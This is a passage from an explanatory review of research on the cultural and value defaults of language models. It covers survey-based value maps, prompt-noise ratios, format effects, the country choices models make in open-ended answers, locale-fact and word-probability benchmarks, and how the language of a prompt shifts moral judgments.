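Pourdavood then turned each question into a request for advice. The question on homosexuality became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay, and the one on military rule came from a citizen whose friends want a popular general to take over a corrupt country. Claude answered each message once with no country named and once for each of 12 countries, named in the message's opening line, such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another instance of Claude placed the advice on the original survey scale and labelled its style. A human coder checked 40 of the 715 answers and almost always agreed.

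The stated country hardly affected the substance of the answers. The average shift was 0.108 standard deviations in size, about half of what researchers usually call a small effect, and no country's shift was statistically significant. In three quarters of the comparisons with survey data for the stated country, the coded position did not change. Where it did, it moved towards that country's average 60 per cent of the time.

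Pourdavood concludes that Claude adjusted its framing to the country while keeping its position. The evidence that its position stayed the same is stronger than the evidence that its framing changed. Pourdavood found some softening of tone, but the mix of styles was largely uniform across the 12 countries, and Claude explicitly deferred to the user's culture or values in only 3.5 per cent of all answers. Style varied far more by topic than by country. Claude gave a clear directive in 80 per cent of answers about gender and family, and in 13 per cent of answers about whether acts such as abortion and euthanasia are morally permissible.

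The country cue was weak. A person who writes from Egypt may be a tourist and has not asked for an Egyptian opinion. Tao and colleagues gave a much stronger instruction, telling their models to be someone born in the country, so the two results don't conflict. Yet the one-sentence cue in Jeripity Venkata's audit did make advice somewhat less individualist. The ten-point approval scale may also be too coarse to detect such a change, since advice to support a gay son can take quite different forms in Stockholm and Cairo and still get the same score.

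### Did the constitution cause it?

Pourdavood suggests that Claude's written constitution produced this profile. A principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" is an instruction to maximize, so a model that applies it consistently will score at the end of the scale. Pourdavood argues that ordinary preference training instead pulls a model towards the middle of its raters' opinions.

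To test this, a researcher would need two models that differ only in whether training included the constitution, and Pourdavood had no such pair. Removing the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) raised refusals from 15 to 44 per cent and left the remaining answers nearly unchanged, but it does not remove the effects of training. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave very similar answers, but it shares the constitution and probably much else with Claude Sonnet 4. Pourdavood acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of the constitution from those of the training text and human feedback.

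Results from other companies' models are evidence against the constitution being necessary. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten map questions to 12 models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave 10 on homosexuality every time they answered, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. None of the three was trained on Anthropic's constitution. The Claude model in that study, Sonnet 4.6, was less consistent, and its answer to the same question differed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. It also scored lower on self-expression than most of the other models. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is loose because the study used a newer Claude version and its prompt asked for a human being's answer instead of the model's own.

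The contrast with preference training is also doubtful. Slocum and colleagues' formula implies that such training amplifies the majority view among raters, so it can produce answers at the end of a scale without any written principle. A constitution also doesn't always bring a model closest to the same countries. Durmus and colleagues tested a model whose constitution included principles meant to encourage perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers were still closest to those of the United States, Canada and Australia. They also varied the amount of training on human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched.

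Anthropic could settle the question by training copies of one pretrained model with the constitution, without it, and with one written by people from another tradition. Until someone runs that experiment, the constitution remains one plausible cause among several.

### How much of a position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad asked how far anyone can trust a model's place on the map in the first place. They varied two things that should not matter. One was the random seed, which determines the model's choices when it samples an answer. The other was the instruction before the question, which came in 30 versions: ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones. The standard tone followed Tao's wording, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one told it to answer "directly and decisively". For each model and question, they computed a noise-to-signal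 ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten seeds, σ_prompt is the same over the 30 instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question. On homosexuality, Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, had a σ_seed of 1.95 and a σ_prompt of 1.54, while σ_culture was 2.16. Its ratio is (1.95 + 1.54) / 2.16, or 1.62, so its variation across seeds and instructions, added together, was larger than the spread between models.

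The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42 per cent). Nguyen and Ahmad point out that adding the two standard deviations is a cautious choice. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Yi-6B's ratio would then still be above 1, at 1.15, but GPT-4o's ratio on happiness would fall from 1.19 to 0.84, so some of the 49 pairs would pass.

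The table shows where each model landed with the standard tone, and how many of its questions had a ratio above 1.

| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular-rational (y) | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
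| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | no position | no position | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | no position | no position | 4 of 9 |

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, a shift Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Claude's ratios are minimum values because the researchers could not vary its seed. Pourdavood's repeated runs suggest that this omission matters little, since Claude Sonnet 4 seldom changed its answer to the same prompt. Rewording the instruction did change the newer Claude model's answers.

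Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride, so neither can be placed on the map. These refusals are systematic, because developers often train models to avoid contested topics, which are also the topics on which countries differ most. Plotting each model using only the questions it answered would compare models on different sets of questions.

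Nguyen and Ahmad describe standardising the averages of 88 countries, whereas Tao and colleagues standardised the answers of individuals. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so the same answer of 10 counts as more extreme on Nguyen and Ahmad's map. The position of (3.35, 0.50) that they cite from Tao and colleagues looks close to their own result for GPT-4o, but the two may be on different scales.

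A more basic issue is that the ratio divides each model's noise by the spread between models and leaves out human answers. It therefore rises as models become more alike, even if their noise stays the same. Suppose the 12 models' average answers to a ten-point question all fell between 8.8 and 9.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15, while the average human answer was 4. If each model's noise were 0.3, every ratio would be 2 and every model would fail. Yet all of them would be about five points from the human average, which would be overwhelming evidence of a shared lean.

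A high ratio therefore means that researchers cannot reliably tell the models apart on that question. The models may still all differ from most of humanity in the same way, and the results suggest that they do. All ten models with a position on the map fall in its self-expressive half, and both alternative tones moved them, on average, further towards self-expression and secular values. This lean towards self-expression is a weaker finding than closeness to Finland or New Zealand, because the self-expressive half also includes countries outside the West.

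### What the Chinese and Arabic models can show

Nguyen and Ahmad go further and argue that the lean comes less from training data than from the survey itself. They reason that if training text determined a model's values, models for Arabic or Chinese speakers should move towards those populations. The three Qwen models come from China and were trained heavily on Chinese text, but they fall on the self-expressive side. AceGPT, which had additional training on Arabic text, has no position.

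AceGPT's missing position is not evidence in either direction. For illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad also filled in its missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This gave the model a self-expression score of about 0.5 and a secular score of about 1.5, near East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any Arab country. They don't endorse this estimate, with good reason, because AceGPT gave only four usable answers out of 30 on the importance of God. If the estimate is taken seriously, AceGPT's self-expression score is the lowest of any model in the study, which is in the direction of the Arab countries, but its secular score is in the opposite direction. Seeing what Arabic training did would require comparing AceGPT with the same model before that training.

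The Qwen results are mixed as well. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B are by far the most secular models in the table, and Confucian societies also score high on secular values on this map. Chinese text might have shifted these models on the vertical axis but not the horizontal one. However, the larger Qwen2.5-7B scores −0.60, below the middle, and the next most secular model is Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google. Small size could therefore explain the pattern as well as Chinese text.

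All the questions were also in English. Since language is a cue, the mixture account predicts that Qwen's answers to English questions will lean toward the values of English-speaking countries, and post-training on other assistants' answers could add to that lean. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that English-only testing leaves the question open. Their results show that a model's values don't always match those of its home country, but they aren't evidence against training data as a cause.

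The survey itself could still contribute to the cultural lean. For instance, a model that tends to choose the ends of scales or the first option would get a cultural position from that tendency alone. Researchers can check for this by changing the format of the questions but not their content.

### When the format matters more than the country

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether question format changes the answers of five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the options, so that "very important" came last instead of first. Separately, they had the models reply with either the full text of an option or only its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation among the 15 countries compared, which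 was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They found similar instability in a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposing cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models then rated the versions. The models' preferences depended on whether they rated the letters side by side or separately, how many points the scale had, and whether they played a hiring manager or a career coach. Asking for reasons before the rating had the largest effect.

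Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o forced choices between two outcomes and reported that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries. It ranked them unequally on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

The researchers had the models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, scored the answers on six cultural dimensions, and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the grouping from all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of real national scores, so this limit comes from culture as much as from the models. A ten-question survey on God, abortion and petitions does not show what a population thinks about caring for ageing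 parents, and it probably does not show what a model would say about it either.

Khan and colleagues are more pessimistic than Tao's group about steering models with country names. Under one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as the countries were from each other, and a prompt tuned on real survey answers reduced this ratio only to 1.94. Part of the gap may again come from comparing single answers with national averages, which are closer together than individual people's answers are. An individual Brazilian's answers might also be further from Brazil's averages than Brazil's averages are from Mexico's.

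They do not go as far as calling survey tests invalid, and the problems weaken some findings more than others. A shift of one between-country standard deviation is enough to change a model's closest match from Germany to New Zealand. It is much less likely to move a model from close to northern Europe on dozens of questions to close to Jordan. The broad lean has appeared in tests with ten questions and with 2,556, with single answers and with distributions of answers, and in models from several companies. The evidence is much weaker for precise claims about which country a model resembles, or which of two models is more Western.

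### What a sound survey test needs

Rewording the prompt is the most important check because it has changed results the most. A researcher should vary the instruction, the tone, the order of the options and the form of the reply, and include a neutral option where it makes sense, but keep the question as human respondents saw it. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed "How important is God" to a phrase about "the role of God" to avoid refusals, the item became the least reliable of the ten. With the original wording restored, it was the sixth least reliable. The researcher should also repeat each prompt but report those results separately, since a model can give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to the next.

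The test should use several languages, with the official translations of the survey where they exist. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) has a broad design of this kind, with 101 questions, seven languages and 13 language–country combinations, for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models. Its 21,008 rows work out at one for each combination of question, language–country pair, model and prompt, so it seems to have no repeats for estimating sampling noise. Adding ten repeats would take more than 200,000 responses, which may be why few studies combine such broad coverage with repeats.

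Survey results should list a model's refusals question by question. A model that gives liberal answers to 40 questions and declines 15 on religion has a different default from one that answers all 55. Scoring the first model's refusals as midpoint answers would make it look more moderate than it is.

Finally, the comparison should account for variation within countries. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts World Values Survey respondents into five types by their values and finds that countries differ mainly in how many people of each type they have. A model may therefore resemble a type of person found in every country more than it resembles any country. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that earlier tests treated answers to different questions as independent. People's views on God and abortion, for instance, tend to be linked, so a model could match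 the national average on both while combining them in a way that few people do.

A researcher could address both points by scoring individual respondents the same way as the model, then counting how many people in each country give answers similar to the model's. If the figures were, to invent an example, 20 per cent of Danes, 8 per cent of Americans and 1 per cent of Jordanians, readers would learn how rare the model's stated values are in each country, and that some Jordanians share them.

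## Open-ended answers when no culture is named

The most direct way to find a model's cultural default is to ask an open-ended question that names no culture. A knowledge quiz question such as "Which number do people in Spain dial in an emergency?" specifies the country, so it doesn't test which country the model would assume if the user named none. A model could answer every quiz question correctly and still give "911" to a Spanish user who hadn't mentioned Spain.

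In an example from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model had the knowledge, but asking in Japanese was not enough to bring it up.

Multiple-choice questions can also hide a model's cultural default, because they offer answers the model might not have produced by itself. In *The Culture Within*, three models answered open-ended questions with no country named, and their answers fitted Anglophone countries better than other countries by 22 to 26 percentage points. When the same models picked from a list, the gap ranged from 11 points to slightly below zero.

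Open-ended answers are harder to score because there is no answer key, so most researchers count things that are easy to recognise in a text, such as countries, legal facts and dishes. This makes very large studies possible, but a count of dishes may be only weakly related to the values behind a piece of advice.

### Three measures of a default

Suppose 100 people ask a model the same open question without naming a country, and 70 of the answers suit country A, 15 suit B, 10 suit C and 5 suit D.

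The simplest measure is the top share, the percentage of answers that go to the leading country. Here it is 70 per cent.

Evenness uses all four numbers. It is the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of spread, divided by the highest value that entropy could take with four countries:

evenness = −(0.70 ln 0.70 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.10 ln 0.10 + 0.05 ln 0.05) / ln 4 = 0.914 / 1.386 ≈ 0.66

An even split would score 1, and a model that always answered for A would score 0.

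A researcher measures the gain in fit by asking again with the user's country named and checking how much more often the answer suits that user. The last two columns below are based on more invented numbers. Without a country in the prompt, the model cannot distinguish between the users, so a user from D gets a suitable answer only 5 per cent of the time.

| User's country | Suitable answers, no country named | Suitable answers, country named | Gain |
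|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| B | 15% | 80% | 65 points |
| C | 10% | 75% | 65 points |
| D | 5% | 60% | 55 points |

The top share doesn't measure how the other answers are spread. If 70 of 100 answers are A, the top share is 70 per cent whether the other 30 all go to B or are split equally among B, C and D. Evenness is 0.44 in the first case and 0.68 in the second.

Evenness doesn't measure which country gets the most answers, so a model fixed on Japan can score the same as one fixed on the United States. It can also fall when answers become more varied. If one of A's answers went to a fifth country, E, the maximum entropy would rise from ln 4 to ln 5 and evenness would drop from 0.66 to 0.60.

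The gain shows which users have to supply extra information to get a good answer, but it should be reported separately for each country. If the four countries have equal numbers of users, the average fit without a named country is 25 per cent whatever the default is, because the four shares always add up to 100. A small gain may mean that the model's answers already suit the user, as with A, or that the model has too little information about the country to improve its answers when the country is named. A stereotyped answer can also be mistaken for a good fit.

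Veselovsky and colleagues measured such gains in seven models, using questions with one American and one local option, such as which of two first names is more likely. They call the gain the explicit–implicit localization gap. It was usually above 10 points, and reached 68 for Aya-8B, a small multilingual model, in Bengali. The gap averaged 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the prompts that named a country were in English and the others were in the local language, so weak Bengali would widen the gap, just as an American default would.

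Naming the country also made the models' short stories more alike and more reliant on stereotypes. Without cultural context, GPT-4o declined to choose on 64 per cent of the questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names. Declining is a reasonable response to an ambiguous question, though the benchmark counts it as a failure to answer.

All three measures assign each answer to a country, so they can describe a default or a switch but could not count an answer that combined two traditions.

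### The country a model picks

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) made models choose a country. They wrote 1,320 questions with the help of GPT-5.1, 20 for each of 66 subtopics from etiquette to labour, and removed any that hinted at a location. In a typical prompt, they asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to be brief and pick the place. With translations into 23 other languages, the set has 31,680 questions.

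Eight models answered all the questions. One of the eight, GPT-4o-mini, also acted as the judge, listing up to five countries or regions that each answer referred to. The researchers checked 264 of these extractions by hand, in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and found 98 per cent correct. They did not check the other 20 languages.

The models usually chose a country where the language of the prompt is official, such as Greece for a question in Greek. The table gives the share of such answers, then how often each model mentioned Japan and the United States when prompted in languages that are not official there.

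| Model | Country of the prompt's language | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

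Japan has the most mentions in five models and the United States in two, and the two countries tie in Gemini. India is third overall, with fewer than a third as many mentions as Japan.

This count favours Japan, however. English questions account for 2,893 of Japan's 13,261 mentions but none of the American total, because the United States counts as a home country for English. Japanese questions have the opposite effect, but they would add only 736 American mentions. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan has 10,368 mentions and the United States 8,782. Each country leads in 11 of these languages, with Japan ahead in Chinese, Russian and Spanish, for example, and the United States in Korean, Persian and Swahili. The published figures do not allow the same correction for each model, so the five-to-two result may not hold after correction. Still, the models' attraction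 to Japan shows even in English, where they mentioned it more often than the United States, by 2,893 to 2,028.

The ranking of countries also depends on the topic. The United States leads on geography and the economy, and Japan falls to third or fourth on politics and history. South Korea, which rarely appears on other topics, comes third on media and entertainment.

Across the 24 languages, the models named more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages (rank correlation 0.84). Only 31 per cent of the English answers named an English-speaking country, whereas 83 per cent of the Assamese answers named India. One reading is that larger collections of text cover more of the world. Another is that someone who asks in Assamese probably wants to hear about India, in which case the narrow answers are better.

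### How post-training changes the choice

To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight models the English questions before and after post-training. Mentions of Japan rose in every model, from an average of 148 to 341 out of 1,320 questions. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models, where mentions of China rose sharply. Average evenness fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Part of that fall may come from how evenness is calculated, since the post-trained models named more countries (149 on average, up from 116) and a longer list raises the maximum against which evenness is measured.

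The OLMo models allow a closer look, because a copy from just after supervised fine-tuning is also available.

| Model and stage | Japan | United States | No usable answer | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, pretrained | 64 | 97 | 109 | 0.84 |
| after fine-tuning | 130 | 520 | 252 | 0.63 |
| final | 163 | 566 | 53 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B, pretrained | 61 | 216 | 155 | 0.77 |
| after fine-tuning | 361 | 390 | 33 | 0.65 |
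| final | 221 | 368 | 44 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B, pretrained | 35 | 186 | 608 | 0.74 |
| after fine-tuning | 395 | 212 | 85 | 0.66 |
| final | 478 | 171 | 41 | 0.64 |

In all three, the largest change comes during supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues found that political stances also formed quickly at that stage.

The theory of sharpened shares explains only some of these numbers, because sharpening makes the largest share larger but never changes the order. OLMo-2-7B fits the theory, with the United States ahead at every stage, but Olmo-3-7B does not. Before fine-tuning, it mentioned the United States five times as often as Japan, and afterwards it mentioned Japan nearly twice as often as the United States. Something in the fine-tuning seems to have added a preference that the pretrained model did not have. Auditing the example answers could show whether Japan is unusually common in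 them.

The pretrained models' answers are a weak point in the comparison. These models have only learned to continue text, so they need examples to show them the format. The researchers put sample answers that included countries in the prompt, then discarded any answer that just repeated one of those countries. Nearly half of the pretrained Olmo 3 model's answers were unusable for this or other reasons. Japan and the United States still stood out when the researchers gave the finished OLMo models the same prompt with examples, so the format alone does not explain the change.

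### A favourite example is not a favoured way of life

These results count against one kind of Western default, in which models always pick Western countries when left to choose, but not against the claim that models judge and advise by Western values. A model told to pick a place may look for a good example, as a magazine writer might. A model that describes harmony and respect for elders in Japanese families could still tell the child abroad that their career comes first. The survey evidence also suggests a Western default in values, since GPT-5's stated values were much closer to those of Americans than to those of Japanese people.

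The frequent choice of Japan could reflect an outsider's view. People rarely choose their own country as an example of an interesting custom, and much of the English writing about customs covers Japan. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would not account for Japan also being the most common choice in Chinese and Indonesian. A researcher could start by asking the family question without telling the model to choose a place, then scoring the values in the answer instead of the countries.

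The objects in a story are ambiguous in the same way. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models in 13 languages for short texts about everyday scenes, such as a person having dinner, and looked up where the dishes, books and songs came from. When the prompt named no country, a small Llama model tended to mention things from the country of the prompt's language, along with others from China, Italy and the United States. In English, 3.8 per cent of the items were Italian and 0.4 per cent American, while most had no link to any of the countries tested. But a story in which someone eats spaghetti may well be set in the United States. Zhao and colleagues conclude that cultural awareness in models is more complex than a general bias towards the West, which is fair for dishes and songs, but the study was not designed to measure values.

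Tests closer to values give mixed results. *Metaphors We Compute By* found an American lean for concepts such as freedom but not for family. On the subjective questions in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, the American cue never changed a model's replies the least, although it should have if the models were already answering as Americans. The Chinese cue changed the Qwen model's replies the least.

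Other kinds of evidence do suggest an American default. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that most models write mainly American English when asked only to answer in English, and that asking for British English does not always change this. The internal features measured in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* also pointed most often to the United States. But a model can write about a Japanese custom in American spelling, and neither the custom nor the spelling is enough to tell what advice it would give.

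### Facts that change at the border

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked models for plain facts. Their benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions that make sense everywhere but have different answers in different places, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied answers for 49 combinations of language and country, 2,156 answers in all. The researchers put the questions to 32 models with no other instructions.

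Their global measure shows how often answers outside English include the American fact, beyond what coincidence would produce. Coincidence matters because countries often share a rule. In the dataset, the drinking age in Indonesia is 21, as in the United States, so "21" is a correct answer to the question in Indonesian. For each language, the score is

B_US = (share of responses that include the US answer) − (share of local answers that match the US answer)

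and the researchers average it over the 11 languages other than English. Across the models, 50 per cent of responses included the American answer, compared with an expected 26 per cent, so the average score is 0.24. Individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

An answer can include the American fact without assuming that the user is American. In 17.5 per cent of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. For example, a response to a question in Korean about "my" telephone code listed the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7 per cent, the answer matched the American one but was also correct in a country where the question's language is spoken, such as 911 for a question in Spanish. Only 6.5 per cent of responses replaced the local fact with the American one. One model, asked in French when the constitution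 was signed, gave the date for the US Constitution.

The researchers calculated this excess only for the United States. A model that lists several large countries whenever a question is ambiguous would also mention Japan or France more often than chance predicts, so scores for those countries would show how unusual the American score is. The Korean reply suggests that the American score may be less unusual than the average implies. The responses that replaced local facts are stronger evidence of an American default, but there are far fewer of them.

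The regional measure compares countries that share a language. It divides a country's share of the model's correct matches by its share of the dataset. If Honduras accounted for 2 per cent of the matches in Spanish and 4 per cent of the dataset, it would score 0.5. In Spanish, Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below 1. In French, France scored above 1, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored below 1.

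Scores rose with the number of speakers, by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines", but the number of speakers explains only 41 per cent of the variation between countries. A score of 1 is not obviously the right target, because a model with that score gives Honduras the same weight as Mexico. A model that guessed the user's country in proportion to the number of speakers would be right more often but would still be scored as biased.

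LocQA also compares models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Both versions got the same prompt, with three examples about arithmetic and geography that favour no country. In every model family, the tuned version had the higher American score, while the imbalance between countries that share a language tended to shrink. The tuned models also listed more answers per question, and this increase correlated closely with the rise in the American score (r = 0.95). Longer lists would raise the score of any country that often appears in them. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the result a cultural "tax" on training models to be helpful, but a user in Seoul who gets three telephone codes, one of them correct, loses only a little time.

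A model can lower its American score by not giving a concrete answer. In 18 per cent of responses, the judging model found no answer it could match to any country, and models that gave concrete answers more often tended to have higher American scores (r = 0.80). The ranking of the models changed little when the researchers left those responses out. A model that asks which country the user means deserves credit, but this score favours it only because it has not given a concrete answer.

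Models still gave some American answers when the prompt named another country with a phrase such as "Locale: Mexico". The American fact made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models. Those models made fewer mistakes overall, so the larger share doesn't mean that they gave American answers more often. It does suggest that when a model doesn't know the local fact, the American one is its most likely answer.

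LocQA's questions concern facts such as drinking ages and stop signs, and Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that it does not measure values. The results by topic also show that one kind of default poorly predicts another. The American excess was 0.30 for questions about the state, but 0.05 for questions about law and 0.07 for leisure and culture, the group that includes retirement age and family size.

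### Names, dishes and cities

An older type of test measures how probable a model finds particular words in a sentence. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called CAMeL from Arabic Twitter posts. They removed a word, such as a name, dish or city, from each post and compared the probabilities a model gave to Arab and Western replacements. The benchmark has 20,368 replacements and 628 posts. Of the posts, 250 refer to Arab culture, such as one by someone proud of their Arab cooking, and 378 would suit a word from any culture.

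To calculate the Cultural Bias Score, every Arab word is paired with every Western word, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the Western word the higher probability. For the posts about Arab culture, the score should be close to zero. The 16 models, all trained at least partly on Arabic, mostly scored between 40 and 60 per cent on these posts, about the same as on the neutral posts. Even models trained only on Arabic had high scores, perhaps because much Arabic text is about Western subjects.

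A score of 50 per cent means that the model prefers the Western word half the time, as it would by chance. The most serious finding is therefore that the models hardly responded to the context. Adding examples of Arab words before the post lowered the score for most models, but a special "Arab" marker had little effect.

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages, with 19,530 replacements and four larger models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Some posts made sense only with a local word, such as a Korean post about the dish or drink the writer must try on a trip to Korea. In most cases, the models still gave the Western word the higher probability in 30 to 40 per cent of pairs. That share was only slightly higher for neutral posts, such as one in which the writer is definitely going to eat something today.

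The four models were thus still poor at using the context. But a score somewhat above 30 or 40 per cent on neutral posts would mean that they usually preferred the Asian word when either would do. That preference is a default towards the culture of the language, and it matches how models chose countries in Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' study. Qwen had the best scores in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

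Part of the score may depend on how many pieces, called tokens, the model splits a name into. Camellia multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens, and each extra token can only lower the product. A name split into five tokens is therefore at a disadvantage against one split into two, whatever culture either comes from. CAMeL averaged over the tokens instead, so the two benchmarks' scores are hard to compare.

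Neither benchmark specifies the right score for a neutral post. Naous and colleagues note in the CAMeL paper that the right score depends on the user, since an Arabic speaker in another country may prefer words from the place where they live. The researchers could get a human baseline by counting how often the word they removed from each original post was Western, provided that the way they searched for posts had not already favoured one side.

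## The same model in different languages, in tests and in real conversations

The language of a question affects which countries and dishes a model mentions, so it might also affect the model's moral judgment. If a model has learned different traditions from text in different languages, it might give different reasons when asked about ageing parents in Hindi than in English, and Hindi speakers might recognise those reasons as their own. But the answer could also change because the model understands Hindi less well, because the translation altered a detail of the question, or because any rewording would have changed the answer.

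To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what speakers of each language think. In a made-up example, 70 per cent of Hindi speakers and 40 per cent of English speakers would tell the child abroad to go home. Two models each give that advice in 40 per cent of their English answers, but the first gives it in 65 per cent of its Hindi answers and the second in 15 per cent. Both models vary by 25 points between languages, but in Hindi the first is 5 points from the speakers and the second is 55 points away.

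A model's answers can therefore vary by language without being faithful to a culture. To be faithful, they have to move towards the speakers' own answers, and further than they move when the question is reworded within one language. The model's reasons have to fit too, because it can reach the local verdict by an argument that nobody there would use. Even a model that met all these conditions would only have shown that it can switch between traditions when the language changes.

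### Whether language changes the answers

The strongest evidence that a model's answers shift to fit the culture associated with a language comes from psychology. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. In Chinese, its answers were more interdependent, putting the group ahead of the individual, and more holistic, paying more attention to context. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern. When GPT had to choose a slogan for an insurance company, it leaned towards "Your family's future" in Chinese and "Your future" in English, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, a summary from the lead author's university.

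Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tried to reproduce the result with eight models and 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 in the original tasks. They found no consistent effect of prompt language and concluded that the original pattern came from particular models and tasks. However, across the four main experiments, seven of the 32 combinations of model and experiment showed a significant language effect, when chance alone would produce one or two. No model showed the effect in every experiment.

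Sun and Wang's design may also have hidden some of the effect. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote their own, and they required the models to justify each answer. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. According to MIT Sloan, a similar instruction in English shifted answers towards the Chinese pattern. If the instruction had the same effect here, changing the language would have made little further difference.

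According to Osmonbekov (2026), two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's position on political topics when questioned in Chinese rather than English. Moral dilemmas are a better test of value traditions. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) used them to study where a language effect arises. They collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

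Li and colleagues translated every dilemma and tested nine models on all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. Changing the language in which a model wrote out its reasoning shifted its share of guilty verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average, and changing the story language shifted it by about 3.5. Yet for most models, the two changes reversed a similar number of individual verdicts. The reversals from changing the story language must therefore have largely cancelled out, as misreadings or small translation differences would, while those from changing the reasoning language went more consistently in one direction.

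Most models judged more leniently when everything was in Chinese. But the order in which moral considerations mattered to their verdicts hardly changed between conditions (average rank correlation 0.88), so they seem to have applied much the same priorities less strictly. The leniency may also have causes unrelated to Chinese ethics. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The instruction to reason in Chinese could include the words "You are a native Chinese speaker", which is itself a cultural cue. Asking the models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the leniency without removing it.

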